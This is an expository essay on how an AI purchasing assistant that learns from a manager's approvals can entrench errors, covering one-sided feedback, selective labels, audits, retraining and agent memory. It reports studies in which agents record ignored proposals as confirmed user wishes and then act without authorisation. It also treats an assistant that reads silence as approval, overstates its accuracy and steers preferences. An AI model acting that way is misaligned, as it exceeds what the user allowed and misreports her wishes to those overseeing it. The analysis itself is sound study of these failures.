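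Critics of approval as a target can accept all of this and still object to an assistant that shapes the approvals it learns from. They can ask for approvals given with full information, or after the results are known, without letting the assistant overrule anyone. OpenAI's plan to weight long-term satisfaction is a step in this direction because it relies on users' later judgement. The harder disagreement is about what the assistant should do when no considered answer is available and it has to rely on either a quick yes or its own theory of what the user wants.

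The over-optimisation experiments don't bear on this disagreement, because they defined true quality as the gold model's score and so show only what happens when a predictor gets its target wrong. The GPT-4o case is more relevant, because real users liked a model that OpenAI withdrew days later. But OpenAI didn't report whether those users changed their minds, so we don't know whether their considered judgement differed from their ratings. Williams and colleagues' experiment supports the critics if even a few real users resemble the simulated ones. On the other side, Milli and colleagues' simulated robots sometimes did worse than robots that simply obeyed when they acted on preferences inferred from an incomplete model.

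A more direct test would compare quick approvals and inferred preferences with the user's later judgement. A builder could record the manager's answer to each of 100 proposals, along with the assistant's separate estimate of what she would want on reflection. A month after each purchase, the builder would show her the goods, the full price and the alternatives, and ask whether she would buy them again. If her original answers matched these later judgements 90 times and the assistant's estimates 80 times, overriding her whenever the two differed would have made her worse off on balance. The test would need to include a few purchases she had refused, made with her agreement and preferably with a right of return.

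## How correction loops repair errors or entrench them

To compare the manager's quick answers with her later judgement, the builder has to ask her to judge the same purchases again. Nobody does this in ordinary use, so her chance to correct a wrong prediction depends on what the assistant did with that prediction.

| Predicted chance of approval | What the assistant does | Feedback if the prediction is wrong |
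|---|---|---|
| 97% | Buys without asking | A complaint, if she notices and bothers to object |
| 55% | Asks her | Her answer |
| 3% | Never proposes the purchase | None, unless she asks for the item herself |

The manager therefore corrects confident errors least often, whether they are false approvals or false refusals. Suppose she sees 30% of the entries in her daily summary and objects to 60% of the unwanted purchases she sees. She then complains about 18% of unwanted purchases, so the assistant makes the same mistake five or six times, on average, before she first complains.

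The assistant can also become more confident as a result. If ten of its 100 automatic purchases are unwanted, it can expect about two complaints. If it counts silence as approval, it will estimate that she approves of 98% of such purchases, when she actually approves of 90%. An assistant that needs 95% confidence to act alone should have asked about all of them, but after retraining on this record it will ask even less often.

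### One-sided feedback and selective labels

Researchers call this one-sided feedback, or "apple tasting", because you can only tell whether an apple is good by biting it. *Apple Tasting* (2023) defines a formal version in which a learner predicts 0 or 1 for each case and sees the right answer only when it predicts 1. Spam filters are a common example, because people report the spam that reaches their inbox but seldom search the spam folder for mail they wanted.

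Learning is still possible with one-sided feedback. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) proves that if a learner can learn a set of rules in the easiest standard setting, where it sees every answer and one of the rules is exactly right, it can also learn them from one-sided feedback, even without making random choices. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies a learner that also picks which case to judge next, as the office assistant picks what to propose.

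The same problem affects existing data. A court learns whether a defendant reoffends on bail only if a judge released him. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) points out that a model trained on such records estimates the outcome for people judges chose to release, not for defendants in general. Similarly, the manager's record shows how often she approves what the assistant chose to propose.

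More data of this kind doesn't help. Chen, Li and Mao (2025) explain in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* that as more labelled cases are added, the error rate on them settles at the rate for cases like those. Suppose the assistant considers 1,000 purchases, proposes 700 and is wrong about 21 of them, for a measured error rate of 3%. If the user would also have wanted 90 of the 300 it didn't propose, it made 111 errors in 1,000 decisions, and its true error rate is 11.1%.

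De-Arteaga and colleagues examined calls to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where the data recorded whether a child was later placed outside the home only if a call worker had chosen to investigate. In a partly artificial version of the data, a model trained only on investigated calls did badly on calls that workers confidently dismissed. Testing it on investigated calls alone did not reveal the problem. To fix this, the researchers treated the workers' near-unanimous dismissals as correct answers. That is reasonable when experts made the decisions, but the office assistant can't do the same, because the assistant itself decided not to propose those purchases and would be counting its own guesses as evidence.

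### How one unlucky refusal can last for ever

Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020), in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story*, proved that a learner can stay wrong permanently even while it keeps receiving feedback. Their learner estimates the value of each case and accepts it if the estimate is above a cutoff. For example, a company hires applicants whose expected revenue exceeds the cost of hiring them, and sees the actual revenue only for the people it hires. After each round, the learner refits its model to all the accepted cases. The learner is greedy because it always takes the decision that looks best now and never accepts a case just to learn from it.

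The theorem concerns one kind of case that makes up a tenth of the stream and has nothing in common with the rest, so the other cases provide no information about it. Its true value is c + τ, slightly above the cutoff, so the learner should always accept it. The learner begins with a random sample that includes n′ cases of this kind, and each observed value contains random noise with a standard deviation of 1. In a linear model, the learner's first estimate is then normally distributed around c + τ with a standard deviation of 1/√n′. It falls below the cutoff with probability:

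P(estimate below c) = P(Z < −τ√n′)

Here Z is a standard normal variable. The theorem assumes that τ is at most 1/√n′, which makes this probability at least 16%. If it happens, the learner rejects every later case of this kind, so it gets no new evidence about them and never changes its estimate. Each rejection loses τ. After T rounds, n of them in the starting sample, the expected loss is at least:

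0.16 × 0.1 × τ × (T − n)

The loss grows in proportion to time, so the average loss never approaches zero. The opposite mistake, overrating a bad kind of case, doesn't last, because the learner accepts some of these cases, sees the results and lowers its estimate.

The condition on τ limits the damage. With 100 early cases, the guarantee covers only values within 0.1 of the cutoff, and the learner loses little by rejecting those, but τ can be as large as the noise when there is only one early case. So the assistant is most likely to make serious permanent errors about kinds of purchase for which it had few early answers.

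Suppose the assistant finds a new paper supplier. It starts with one imaginary approval and one imaginary refusal, so it estimates a 50% chance that the manager will approve an order. It proposes an order only when that estimate is at least 50%. Its first proposal comes during a drivers' strike, so the manager refuses, and the estimate falls to 1/3. The strike ends a week later, and she would now approve 80% of orders from this supplier. But because the estimate is below 50%, the assistant never proposes another order, and the estimate stays at 1/3.

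This can happen without a strike. The assistant drops a supplier as soon as her refusals outnumber her approvals, so if she has an 80% chance of approving each order, the chance that it ever drops the supplier is 0.2/0.8, or 25%. The first order alone accounts for 20 of those percentage points. The assistant would eventually drop every supplier she mostly refuses, but it would also drop a quarter of the suppliers whose orders she approves 80% of the time.

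### Accepting uncertain cases in order to learn

Jiang and colleagues' remedy adds a bonus for uncertainty. The learner accepts a case when:

predicted value + ρ × uncertainty > c

The uncertainty is large when the learner has accepted few similar cases, and ρ sets how much weight it gets. If the supplier is the only feature, the uncertainty is 1/√n after n answers about that supplier. With ρ at 0.5, the first refusal leaves the paper supplier with a score of 33% + 50% = 83%, so the assistant proposes it again. It stops proposing the supplier after three refusals in a row, when the score is 20% + 29% = 49%. The chance of ever dropping a supplier she would approve 80% of the time falls from 25% to about 1%. However, she has to refuse three times, instead of once, before the assistant drops a supplier she never wants.

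Jiang and colleagues proved that the total loss with their method grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss shrinks towards zero. Reducing the average loss to ε takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds, compared with 1/ε³ in their guarantee for a learner that stops learning after one batch of data. The proof assumes that the model can represent the true pattern, so it doesn't cover a manager whose reason is missing from the data.

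Jiang and colleagues also tested the method on ten public datasets, against the greedy learner and five others that added random choices or a fixed bonus. It had the lowest loss in 33 of the 40 comparisons in their main results. On German credit data, with logistic regression and a cutoff that rejects half the applicants, its loss was 20.3, compared with 35.7 for the greedy learner. On a bank marketing dataset with the same settings, both had a loss of 23.2. Real cases usually have features in common, so a greedy learner can often correct one kind of error from evidence about another. They also cite a study of spam filtering in which a greedy learner did better than one that accepted some rejected mail at random.

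### Exploring by asking

The office assistant is trying to predict the manager's answer, so it can simply ask her, whereas a lender has to lend money to an unusual applicant to find out whether he repays. If an unwanted order is 50 times as bad as an interruption, exploring a supplier she never wants means three interruptions if the assistant asks, and the equivalent of 150 if it buys. Buying would also teach the assistant less, since she complains about only 18% of unwanted purchases.

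An assistant shouldn't take harmful actions to learn what a user wants. If it ends a supplier's contract to find out whether the manager wanted that, it has already done the damage, and its builder can't justify this by pointing to better decisions later. Asking has limits too. The manager can't judge a new coffee from a description, so a small trial, such as a single bag, may be worthwhile. The assistant should ask for her consent to the trial, then for her verdict once she has tasted the coffee.

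### Retraining on the assistant's own results

Builders often retrain a predictor on its latest results. Performative prediction is the study of models that change what they predict, as when a bank's lending rules change how applicants manage their money. In the usual theory, repeated retraining can settle on a model that is the best for the situation it creates. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining can fail to reach such a model if it learns only from the cases it accepts, even when the model doesn't change anyone's behaviour.

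Their proof uses a small example that also works for purchases. Suppose 90% of possible orders are from supplier A and 10% are from supplier B, and the manager would approve them all. The model has a single weight between 0 and some limit, and raising it increases the predicted approval for B and lowers it for A. If the model were trained on the manager's answers for all possible orders, the best weight would be 0, which predicts 50% approval for both suppliers. But with any positive weight, the assistant orders only from B. The manager approves every one of those orders, so retraining on them pushes the weight to its limit. With a limit of 4, the model then predicts 98% approval for B and 2% for A.

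No sensible builder would use a model this crude, and the example shows only how far wrong retraining can go. The mechanism could still affect better models, because each success with B makes the model look right without testing its predictions about A.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose training on the worst case for unseen answers. The builder uses similar cases to set a range for the chance of approval. If the manager approves 95% of $50 orders, and the builder assumes that this rate changes by at most one percentage point for every $10, her approval rate at $250 must be between 75% and 100%. In a lending simulation with 400 rounds of retraining, this method stayed closer than any alternative to the model trained on every answer. The theory guarantees only that it stays within a certain distance of that model, not that it converges. The builder can't learn the assumed rate of change from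 accepted cases alone. In one experiment, the researchers estimated it from a few applicants whom the simulation accepted at random.

Builders can make the problem worse by discarding the mistakes they do find. In *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback*, Yuan (2026) trained small language models to sort bank customers' messages into ten categories, telling them only whether each choice was right. The table compares the results after 5,000 messages of a common practice, retraining only on the right choices, with those of a method that also uses the wrong ones.

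| | Right choices only | Right and wrong choices |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.5% | 93.1% |
| Expected calibration error | 7.8% | 2.5% |
| Share decided at 95% confidence or more | 91.6% | 74.3% |
| Errors among those decisions | 5.8% | 1.4% |

The model trained only on its successes decided more messages by itself, and its error rate on them was about four times as high. More than half of the wrong choices in the log were made only because the model picked among the options at random instead of always taking its top-ranked option. A model that always took its top-ranked option would never have learned that these choices were wrong.

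Yuan simulated the feedback from correct labels and trained the first version only once, so the exact gap is uncertain. In a further test, he reversed 20% of the feedback at random. This raised the calibration error of the second method from 2.6% to 16.4%. When the rate of reversal, f, is known, a builder can correct the confidence p:

corrected confidence = (p − f) / (1 − 2f)

If 20% of the feedback is wrong (f = 0.2), the correction raises a confidence of 74% to 90%. It reduced the calibration error to 5.1%. The correction assumes that feedback is equally likely to be wrong in either direction, which doesn't fit a manager who often overlooks bad purchases but rarely refuses good ones.

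### Auditing confident decisions

An audit tests the predictor by asking the user about a case it was confident enough to decide alone. The assistant might pick one in ten of its automatic purchases at random and ask the manager before buying, so that she can still stop a bad one. It should also ask about a random sample of the purchases it would have held back, because otherwise she never sees the ones it wrongly refused.

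If a share e of the automatic purchases is wrong, the chance that n random audits include at least one error is:

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

| Share of automatic purchases that are wrong | Chance that 20 audits include an error | Audits for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99% | 14 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 2,995 |

If 5% of automatic purchases are wrong, 20 audits will miss every error about a third of the time. Twenty audits without an error rule out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above about 14%. Ruling out rates above 5% with the same confidence takes 59 audits without an error. An assistant that makes 30 automatic purchases a week and audits a tenth of them needs 20 weeks to reach 59 audits, and the manager's preferences may change in that time.

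These figures assume she spots every error. If she spots 60%, reaching a 95% chance of catching one takes 99 audits instead of 59. If she is as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, it takes about 440 audits. A few audits she reads carefully are more useful than many that look like every other request. The assistant can schedule audits for a quiet time of day and show her the full price and the alternatives.

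Random audits measure the error rate, but most of them confirm that she wanted the toner. Targeted audits find errors faster by concentrating on purchases that are unusual, expensive or of a kind she hasn't judged for months. But the builder can't treat the error rate among targeted audits as the rate for all purchases. The solution is to give every purchase some chance of an audit, record that chance, and weight each error by its inverse:

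estimated errors = sum over errors found of 1 / P(audit)

Suppose the assistant makes 360 routine purchases and 40 unusual ones in a quarter. It audits each routine purchase with a 5% chance and each unusual one with a 50% chance, which gives 18 and 20 audits. The manager finds one error among the audited routine purchases and four among the unusual ones. The raw error rate is 5 out of 38, or 13%. But adjusted for the audit rates, the routine error counts as 1/0.05 = 20 errors and each unusual one as 1/0.5 = 2, so the estimate is 28 errors in 400 purchases, or 7%. A single routine audit contributed 20 of those 28 errors. If that audit had found no error, the estimate would have been 2%, so the builder shouldn't rely on one quarter's figure.

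De-Arteaga and colleagues use the same weights but have to estimate the chance that each case received a label. The assistant's builder sets this chance for each purchase and so knows it exactly. Weighting can't make up for a chance of zero, so if the assistant never audits purchases from a supplier it has dropped, the remaining audits can't reveal that the manager would now approve them.

### Guesses recorded as facts

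An assistant can also entrench an error by storing its own idea as something the user said. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that offers to decline future sales pitches without asking the user each time. The user changes the subject. Weeks later a pitch arrives, and the assistant declines it as if the user had agreed.

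Chen and colleagues wrote pairs of conversation histories in which the assistant made the same proposal and the user either accepted or ignored it. The agent should later act if the user accepted the proposal and ask if the user ignored it. With four common memory systems and four language models, agents got both cases right in at most 23% of pairs. When given the whole conversation instead, they scored between 3% and 14%. Some of these failures were harmless, because an agent that asked in both cases also failed the pair. But with the full conversation, Qwen3.8-Flash was 44 percentage points more likely to carry out an ignored proposal than to take the same action when nobody had proposed it.

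They also inspected the memories of two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. When these agents kept an ignored proposal, they recorded it as confirmed information or a fact about the user between 86% and 100% of the time. Anyone who checked such a memory for the user's wishes would find the assistant's suggestion, with nothing to distinguish it from an instruction.

The researchers' remedy is a ledger that lists who proposed each arrangement, whether the user accepted it, where it applies and which messages support this. The agent must consult it before any action with consequences. With one of the memory systems, this reduced unauthorised actions from 30% to 9% for one language model and from 44% to 8% for another. Some of the benefit came from the checks themselves. A comparison system applied the same checks without a ledger, and the ledger clearly improved on it for only one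 of the two models.

The histories were synthetic, and real users are often less clear. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, users accepted 41.3% of the assistant's proposals only implicitly and didn't respond to another 24.3%. The agents treated these two cases alike. So a ledger should also record when a user only seemed to agree, and the assistant should confirm the arrangement before acting on it for the first time.

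A memory system can also attribute a preference to the wrong person. *Reglos* (2026) reports that its personal memory system recorded a sister's or colleague's preferences as the user's own after the user mentioned them. If the manager writes that Priya hates instant coffee, the assistant may stop ordering it for everyone.

A false entry in memory tends to survive. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted distorted values in an agent's memory and found that 80% were still there at the end of the conversation. The agent cited the distorted record in 97% of its wrong answers. A distortion raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when nothing else in memory supported the right answer, and by 10 points when other records did. An assistant that stores the manager's original messages beside its notes is therefore more likely to find the mistake.

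### Why deleting a rule may not remove it

Suppose the assistant infers from a few orders that the manager wants to use only her usual supplier. It follows this rule for 40 orders, and then she deletes the rule. The record still contains those 40 orders, so the assistant may infer the same rule again. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this error reproduction.

The agents keep records of what they did and how it turned out, work out guidance for each new task, and discard the guidance afterwards. The table compares success rates when the agents keep that guidance and when they don't, on text-based household tasks and in a simulated online shop.

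| Model and task | Guidance discarded | Guidance kept |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, shop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Discarding the guidance helped in all four cases. The researchers found that new faulty rules were associated with earlier ones but didn't prove that the earlier ones caused them. The tasks also had no user whose wishes the agent had to learn. Their design doesn't fully break the loop, because actions taken under a bad rule remain in the records.

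Zhou and colleagues' system, TellOnce, succeeds in turning a user's corrections into lasting rules. Its results probably differ from those of Wang, Panaganti and Zhou's agents because TellOnce requires the user's own words as support for a rule, whereas the agents inferred rules from their own behaviour. The office assistant can keep "not before the new budget year" as a rule and work out its own theories afresh each time.

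Corrections also may not last. *KEEPER* (2026) describes an agent whose memory wrongly recorded that it was in the bathroom when it was in the kitchen. One update corrected the location but kept a false claim about what was in a pot, and a later update made the location wrong again. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) reports that an error can disappear from an assistant's answers but remain in its memory and reappear later. In *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), an agent still recommended a historical biography after a user's preference had changed from non-fiction to contemporary fiction. A builder should therefore test a correction on the next request and again some weeks later.

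### Defaults the user stops resisting

The manager may eventually give up correcting "Best regards". If the assistant counts unedited drafts as approved, it will then become more confident in that closing.

Sometimes she can't reject a default because she can't see it. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) compares an assistant's answers to the same question with and without a stored preference for short, simple ones. The preference led assistants to omit, without telling the user, information that mattered to her decision. If the office assistant drops the cancellation fee from a comparison of two suppliers, she will probably choose one without asking about the fee, and her approval will look like evidence that she likes brief comparisons.

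### When the user's preferences change

Researchers have studied these loops for longer in recommendation services, such as those that suggest films. The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) describes a cycle in which users' choices become data, the data trains a model, and the model decides what users see next. This cycle can go wrong in two ways. The system's estimate of a user's taste can become less accurate, or her taste itself can change. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) points out that the first can happen even if her taste stays the same.

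An assistant can mistake the effect of its own proposals for a user's preference. Suppose a manager likes suppliers A and B equally and approves 90% of orders from each, but the assistant proposes 50 orders from A and ten from B. She approves 45 and nine. An assistant that counts approvals will treat this as a five-to-one preference for A and propose A still more often. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020) found a similar drift over repeated rounds of recommendation, and stresses that the change was in the system's representation of users' tastes, not in the tastes themselves. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) gives an example in which a recommender wrongly infers that two users have the same preferences because of what it showed them.

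Random recommendations would prevent this, but users wouldn't enjoy them. The 2022 paper instead adjusts for the fact that a recommendation makes a rating more likely. A simple version of this adjustment is to divide approvals by proposals, which gives 90% for both suppliers. Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, tried to separate recommended choices from those users made on their own. They used only the final table of ratings, which requires strong assumptions. The assistant's builder can instead log whether the manager asked for an item or the assistant suggested it.

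Real changes in preference are harder to detect. After a year of drinking the coffee the assistant chose, the manager may have come to like it, and her approval rate will go up. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) points out that engagement measures don't register such a change, so a system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still appear to perform well. The paper proposes comparing a user's preferences with what they would have been without the recommender. Nobody can observe those hypothetical preferences for any one person, so the researchers estimate them with a model of how preferences change.

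This influence has limits. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) cites evidence that people grow bored with very similar recommendations, which counteracts the loop. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which users who know that content affects them can limit the change in their opinions by consuming less of it. The manager can similarly decline the assistant's choices only if it shows them to her, and she has little chance to do so if it buys without asking.

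If a user comes to prefer the coffee her assistant picks, that may not be an error. People also acquire tastes from colleagues and shops, and she may be glad of this one. The change is more objectionable if the assistant moves her towards whatever it can predict most easily, or towards a supplier that pays its developer. The developer can make this less likely by having the assistant sometimes include an option it wouldn't have picked, and sometimes ask her what she would choose without a suggestion.

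### Conditions for repair

For a correction to repair an error, the manager has to see the error, and correcting it has to be easy enough that she keeps doing it. The model has to be able to represent her reason, or it will attribute the correction to something else. The builder also has to be able to remove old evidence that came from the error. A builder can watch for failures of each condition.

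| Condition | Warning signs |
|---|---|
| The user can see errors | Corrections become rarer, but audits find as many errors as before. The assistant hasn't proposed a supplier or a kind of purchase for months. |
| Corrections are cheap | The user makes the same correction many times and then stops. She does tasks herself that the assistant could do. |
| The model can represent the reason | Audit errors are concentrated in one kind of case and remain after retraining. Corrections of one kind of purchase make predictions for another worse. |
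| The builder can withdraw old evidence | Memory entries don't point to the user's own words. A deleted rule returns in a new form. |

Suppose the manager corrects 12 of every 100 emails in January and four of every 100 in June. The assistant may have improved, or she may have stopped bothering. If random audits of 60 emails a month find eight errors in both months, the assistant almost certainly hasn't improved as much as the drop in corrections suggests. With a true error rate of 4%, 60 audits would find eight or more errors less than 1% of the time. The builder should then stop counting unedited drafts as approved, remove the ones already in the predictor's training data, and have the assistant ask about its closings until the audits improve.

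The builder can withdraw evidence only if the log shows where each item came from. Reglos keeps a pointer from every stored fact to the messages behind it and lets the user undo any memory. The office assistant should also record which rule or prediction led to each purchase. When the manager deletes the rule about the usual supplier, the builder can remove from the evidence the 40 orders it led to and keep the few in which she named the supplier herself.
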